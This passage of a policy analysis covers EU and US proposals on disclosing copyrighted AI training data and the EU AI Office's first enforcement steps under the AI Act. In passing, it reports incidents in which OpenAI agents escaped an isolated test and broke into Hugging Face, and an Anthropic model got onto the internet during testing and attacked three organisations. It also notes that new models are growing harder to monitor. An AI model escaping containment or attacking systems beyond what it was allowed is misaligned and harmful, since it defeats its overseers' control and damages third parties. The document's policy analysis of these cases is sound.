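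#### The European Parliament's resolution

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026). The preamble to the resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), calls for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". In its numbered requests to the Commission, Parliament is less specific and asks for source documentation to go to a trusted intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO).

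The intermediary would notify owners that a provider had used their work. This would suit the photographer best, since she would not have to suspect that a developer had used her pictures or write to each one. But copyright in Europe does not require registration, so the intermediary would have no complete list of photographers to notify. She would probably have to sign up and supply her pictures.

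If a provider did not fully meet its transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used the protected works. This goes well beyond the TRAIN Act, under which the presumption arises only after a developer fails to answer a particular owner.

In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission did not commit to an itemised list. It pointed to its existing template for summaries and its recommendation that providers voluntarily answer questions about particular websites, and promised only to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms". A search by website would miss copies of a photographer's pictures that other people had posted elsewhere.

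### The objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, argues that developers cannot produce a list of the copyrighted works they used. Mullin (2026) explains in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check a dataset against. Some entries, such as a software company's secret code, have no sample that the public can view. In a letter on the 28 May version of the bill, EFF (2026) added that the office's records do not allow mass automated searches, that photographs registered in groups may have little information about each picture, and that someone may register a work after the developer has searched.

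Ownership is also often unclear. Only some of the pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr may be registered, and a forum user may post a poem without saying who wrote it. A developer with billions of such items could not ask about each one.

EFF also expects the cost to strengthen the largest companies, which can afford to try to comply. AB 412 had no minimum company size and covered people who substantially modified an existing model. The final bill exempted models trained only on free public datasets and models that universities or governments used solely for noncommercial research. But a start-up with its own crawler would have had the same duties as Google. Opponents outside industry also included Creative Commons, which provides free licences for creative works, and the consumer group Public Knowledge.

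EFF doubts that owners need a list of the works used in training, since they have already filed more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the US. Some owners can therefore sue without a list, but the number of lawsuits doesn't measure how many others gave up because they lacked evidence or money. The Judiciary Committee's point about obscure artists concerns the owners who gave up.

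A state law also faces the objection that federal copyright law overrides state rules that create rights equivalent to copyright. The committee thought AB 412 probably did not create such rights, because it neither forbade training nor required payment. The committee was less sure whether a court would find that the bill obstructed the federal system, which already provides a subpoena for some copyright disputes. The TRAIN Act avoids these problems because it is a federal bill.

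A coalition of business groups warned that disclosure could expose proprietary information. That risk is serious if the developer must publish a complete list. A competitor could compare the list with the web archive Common Crawl. Pages in the archive but not on the list would mostly be ones the developer had rejected or never collected. With millions of examples of both listed and unlisted pages, the competitor could train a program to imitate the developer's filter, which is the part of its data work with the best claim to secrecy. The competitor could also estimate the shares of code, news and fiction in the data.

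In the preamble to its resolution, the European Parliament states that mere information about the content used "does not constitute trade secrets under EU law". That is too sweeping, because a full list could still be secret as a whole under the EU directive, which a resolution cannot change.

### Matching, registers and presumptions

With matching on request, an owner submits her pictures and the developer checks whether they are in its data. This answers most of the feasibility objection because the developer does not need to identify the owner of every picture. An owner who registers a work late can ask later. The developer still has to decide whether the person asking is the owner, but it has a name, a signature and registration numbers to work with.

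The method also reduces the trade-secret problem, since the photographer learns about at most 2,000 pictures out of perhaps billions. A photo agency with five million pictures could learn much more about a developer's filter, especially if the agency was building its own model. AB 412 did not limit the number of works in a request or require owners to keep the answers confidential. The TRAIN Act's confidentiality rule would be a better safeguard if it let owners share records with their lawyers and others suing the same developer.

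Cost remains a problem for small developers. A company can calculate fingerprints for its dataset once and reuse them, so later requests cost much less than the first. But the fixed cost of building the system weighs more on a company with five employees than on one with 5,000. Business groups also feared penalties for an imperfect list. AB 412's final text partly addressed this concern by giving developers time to correct a violation, but it did not define how accurate a search had to be. A shared public tool, or a longer deadline for small companies, would help more.

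A confidential register would protect trade secrets even from large owners, because only the intermediary would see the full list. Developers would still face the feasibility problem if they first had to sort protected works from unprotected ones. They could avoid this by depositing fingerprints of all their training data, which the intermediary would compare with fingerprints deposited by owners. The Commission is finishing a study of a fingerprint registry, but it is meant for owners who want to refuse training rather than learn about past use. A register holding every developer's data would need funding and would be an attractive target for hackers.

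A related US Senate bill from February 2026 would require developers to notify the Register of Copyrights about the copyrighted works used to build a model, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker, *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026). Without some form of matching, a developer preparing that notice could have the same difficulty identifying works and owners.

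Neither matching nor a register helps if the developer has deleted its data or refuses to answer. A presumption of use deals with both cases, because it puts developers at a disadvantage if they lack records. It does not make a list easier to compile, and it could increase the burden on small companies. Under the European Parliament's wording, a start-up that failed to document one minor dataset might have to prove that it had not used any of millions of works. A fairer rule would apply the presumption only to owners who had asked about their own works and received no adequate answer, and would require developers to keep searchable fingerprints for as long as they offered the model.

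## The EU AI Office's first enforcement actions

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models and to fine those that break the AI Act. The providers' duties had already applied for a year, but until then the Commission could only ask them to comply. By early December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not announced any fines or model evaluations.

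### From a question to a fine

The Commission holds the enforcement powers and uses them through the AI Office. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) matches these powers to four articles of the Act.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information | When it needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or have experts test it, and demand access | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
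| Request for measures (Article 93) | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary; for measures against a systemic risk, after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a provider breaks the rules, or fails to comply with any of the above, intentionally or through negligence |

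Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider's filter against questions about pathogens is weak. It asks for the provider's test results and, if it still has doubts, tests the model. If the tests confirm the problem, it can require a better filter or, at worst, have the model taken off the EU market. Before it does either, it may invite the provider to a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers there binding.

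WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, while one with €200 million could owe up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. New York's maximum fine is $3 million.

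A company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request from the Commission, as Stan points out, though it would probably get a warning first. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the European Commission to send a provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before imposing a fine. If a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep it off the market even before opening proceedings, based on an initial finding that the provider broke the AI Act.

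The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine for it. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts the five years, normally up to a limit of ten, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Digital Omnibus did not postpone any of this. While negotiators were still working on it, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed delay for high-risk systems would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's supervision beyond models to include AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

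### How much of a model the Commission can see

The implementing regulation allows the Commission much deeper access than most outside evaluators have had. It can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive promised outside evaluators similar access, but the pilots that followed appeared much more restrictive.

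The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record its tests, so that the provider cannot study the questions or learn what the regulator suspects.

Each decision requesting access to a model must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Office would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights if it only wanted to know whether a chatbot gives Romanian voters the right election date.

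### Where independent experts come in

The scientific panel, a group of outside experts who advise the AI Office, can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but hasn't been classified that way. The panel has to give its reasons. The Commission may then use any of its powers, but doesn't have to.

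The Commission adopted rules for setting up the panel in March 2025. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), published on 3 August, reports that the panel has 60 members and had recently held its first meeting. Providers therefore had duties for most of a year before the panel met. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

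No alert from the panel had become public by early December. The Act does not require the panel to announce its alerts, so the Office could have received one privately. An alert about the Hugging Face break-in would have added little, since the whole industry knew about it. Alerts should matter more for risks that a provider has missed or kept quiet about. But panel members have no automatic access to providers' documents. They can ask the Commission to request information for them, and otherwise have to rely on public material and their own tests.

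The Commission can appoint experts to conduct an evaluation on its behalf. It normally chooses them through an open call, which it may use to build a standing list, but it can also appoint panel members directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with the provider under evaluation, or any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. Providers may raise concerns about an appointment but cannot veto it.

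These criteria could make it awkward to appoint some of the best-qualified people. Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR were involved in OpenAI's pilots in November 2026. The Commission would have to take that work into account before appointing their staff within the following year, even to test another company's model, but it could still appoint them. Excluding them would protect the Commission from accusations of bias, but would leave it with people who have seen less of how these companies work.

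An evaluation by the Commission's experts would score about 9 on the ten-point scale that gave METR's reviews 5 each. It would earn 2 points each for the fact that the provider does not choose the experts, pay them, set their questions or decide what they may see. It would earn only 1 of the remaining 2 points because the provider can object to the release of its secrets. The Commission has not yet announced its first evaluation, while METR has completed its reviews.

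### Can a provider refuse on trade-secret grounds?

A provider cannot refuse a valid request just because the answer contains a trade secret. Article 78 instead requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the information they receive, including trade secrets and source code.

Providers have a narrower objection, because Article 78 lets authorities request only data that is strictly necessary. If the Office wanted the results of one biology test and asked for every message sent by the people who wrote the test, the provider could reasonably object to handing over all the messages, but it would still have to provide the results.

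Article 78 allows the Commission to share information with national authorities and with the experts it appoints, who must keep it confidential and maintain proper security. The Commission can also exchange information with a foreign regulator if the two have a suitable confidentiality agreement. Authorities can still issue warnings. The article's protection of trade secrets is subject to the exceptions in the EU's trade-secrets directive, for example when someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

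### One report, from provider to public

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a provider's filter against questions about pathogens failed in 12 of 100 attempts to bypass it. The evaluator's report also explains how the filter works and quotes the 12 successful attacks.

1. **From the provider to the AI Office.** A provider that has signed the Code of Practice should already have sent the report, unless its contract with the evaluator got in the way. If it hasn't, the Office can demand the full report under Article 91. A private contract is unlikely to be a good excuse for refusing a legal demand.
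2. **Within the Office.** Officials and appointed experts can read everything, including the attacks. They could repeat them to see whether the provider has fixed the filter.
3. **During proceedings for a fine.** The Commission can set the provider a deadline to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the provider does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim, either because the passage is not secret or because there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The provider then has a week to object before the Commission can order disclosure.
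4. **To the public.** The Act does not require the Commission to publish the report. If the case ends in a fine, the published decision might mention the 12 failures, with business secrets removed. Anyone can also request the report under the EU's rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect an investigation or commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest.

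In EU proceedings, the Commission makes the final decision on redactions, subject to review by the courts, whereas under the three US state laws developers decide what to redact, at least at first. But the EU procedure mainly governs what the Commission may show the parties to a case. The public may learn less from an EU case than from a redacted report in Illinois, where publication is compulsory.

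Under current law, the Commission could publish the number of failures while keeping the filter's design and the attacks secret. Article 78 protects confidential information, but it does not cover everything a provider would prefer to keep private.

The regulation also contains a useful compromise for documents supplied by third parties. Suppose Hugging Face gave the Commission its server logs for a case against OpenAI. OpenAI's staff would see only a redacted version of any logs that the Commission relied on. A few outside lawyers and technical experts hired by OpenAI could normally read the full logs, but could not show them to the company. They would also have to report any job they took with OpenAI or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it.

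### The first requests

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported on 31 July that the Commission was already talking to the two companies about their models' hacking incidents before its powers began. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) said the same day that the Office was likely to begin with safety and security problems common to all providers.

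The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits that date. She did not name the recipients, but said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions. She added that not every provider had, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

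Accounts differ on how many companies received which questions. A Commission spokesman quoted by MLex said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv gives the same figure for questions about copyright alone and treats the safety questions separately. Both could be right if nearly every recipient got the copyright questions and only a few got the others. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

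Virkkunen described four subjects of the safety questions:

- how providers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The question about evaluators' access could be especially valuable because the AI Office can now compare the terms in different evaluators' contracts. Evaluators negotiate these contracts one by one and mostly in private, so they rarely know what terms others have obtained. The AI Office could publish the range of terms without naming any company, which would help evaluators negotiate and help providers see what counts as adequate.

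The Office sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mätzler says the Office's approach was very cooperative before August. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

The AI Office also launched three channels for reporting AI providers. Anyone can use the complaint tool to report providers of AI systems that the Office supervises. People who work with providers of systems or models can report violations securely through the whistleblower tool. Downstream providers can use the third channel to complain about the maker of the model they use. The European Commission promises to keep the reports confidential.

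The public complaint tool covers AI systems, not models, so an illustrator may not be able to use it to report that a model's training-data summary lacks a list of scraped websites. The maker of a tutoring app built on that model has a separate complaint channel and, if its complaint leads to proceedings, a right to comment before the Commission closes them. Copyright owners have at least as much interest in the summary and should have a similar channel.

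### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI, about the break-in at Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, whose model had got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had confirmed them at a summit in Dublin. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the Office had found the documents that the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient.

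The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company can usually answer questions about a past incident from its records, but the monitoring question matters more for the future because the Code relies on providers noticing when a model misbehaves.

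Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a more cautious Commission spokesperson, who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, so no proceedings had opened by 6 December.

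### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

A case against either company would have to deal with Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and Stanciuc notes that legal experts doubted in October that the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

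Article 55 gives the Commission some support because its duty covers risks that stem from a model's development. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Article 2 also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. OpenAI could answer that it intended an isolated test and that the agents' escape did not turn it into a real-world one.

In the OpenAI case, the exemption best fits the internal research model that most of the agents ran on, but copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, OpenAI would find it much harder to describe Sol's role as research before release.

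Timing is another difficulty. The break-in took place in July, before the Commission could impose fines, and a court might not accept a penalty for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a misleading answer to one of its requests, or a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that OpenAI or Anthropic still had not corrected.

If the exemption does cover such incidents, the EU's rules have a serious gap, because a model can do a lot of damage before its developer releases it. Closing that gap would be up to legislators.

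### Thirty-six people and the providers' word

The unit that enforces these rules has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高.

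In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA sent EU leaders an open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including those about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of models from the market.

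The Commission prefers to work in steps. Its AI Act Service Desk calls technical discussions with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. This makes sense because engineers may explain a problem more freely in a discussion than in a letter that their lawyers have checked. A small team also can't take every provider through formal proceedings, and a court defeat in the first case would weaken all the later ones.

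But discussion has had limited effect so far. Many of the largest providers published their training-data summaries only as the start of the Office's enforcement powers approached. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer's incidents were not enough either. The Office then escalated, in line with its approach, but more than four months after the Hugging Face attack it was still assessing written answers.

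METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. If the Office assigned 12 of the unit's 36 people to reviews of that size, they could complete about 20 a year. The Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, so each could have at least one review annually. This estimate is optimistic, because METR's staff were highly experienced and examined one main question. The other 24 people would have to handle all the unit's remaining work. Still, the staff shortage is a better reason to limit reviews to a few important claims than to do no reviews.

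Some checks would require few resources. Suppose a provider reports that its filter fails in 1% of attacks. The Office makes 300 attempts of the same kind and expects about three failures, but finds 12. If the provider's figure were right, 12 or more failures would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The Office could run this test in days, as long as it had access to the same version of the model and the provider did not know which attacks were coming.

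Claims about computing power are harder to check. Suppose a provider says that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold for systemic risk, using 10,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day, so the training should have taken about 26 days, and 29 days would have put the model over the threshold. The Office needs records of how long the training ran, preferably from the data centre's operator rather than the provider. Article 91 covers requests to providers, so the Office might have to rely on the operator's cooperation. This is one reason the signatories want better ways to verify such claims.

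The stepwise approach works well enough for missing paperwork, because anyone can see whether a summary is on a website. But a provider may sincerely believe its safety claims, and a discussion will not reveal that a filter doesn't work. The Office should therefore test a sample of safety claims every year, including those of providers it has no reason to suspect.
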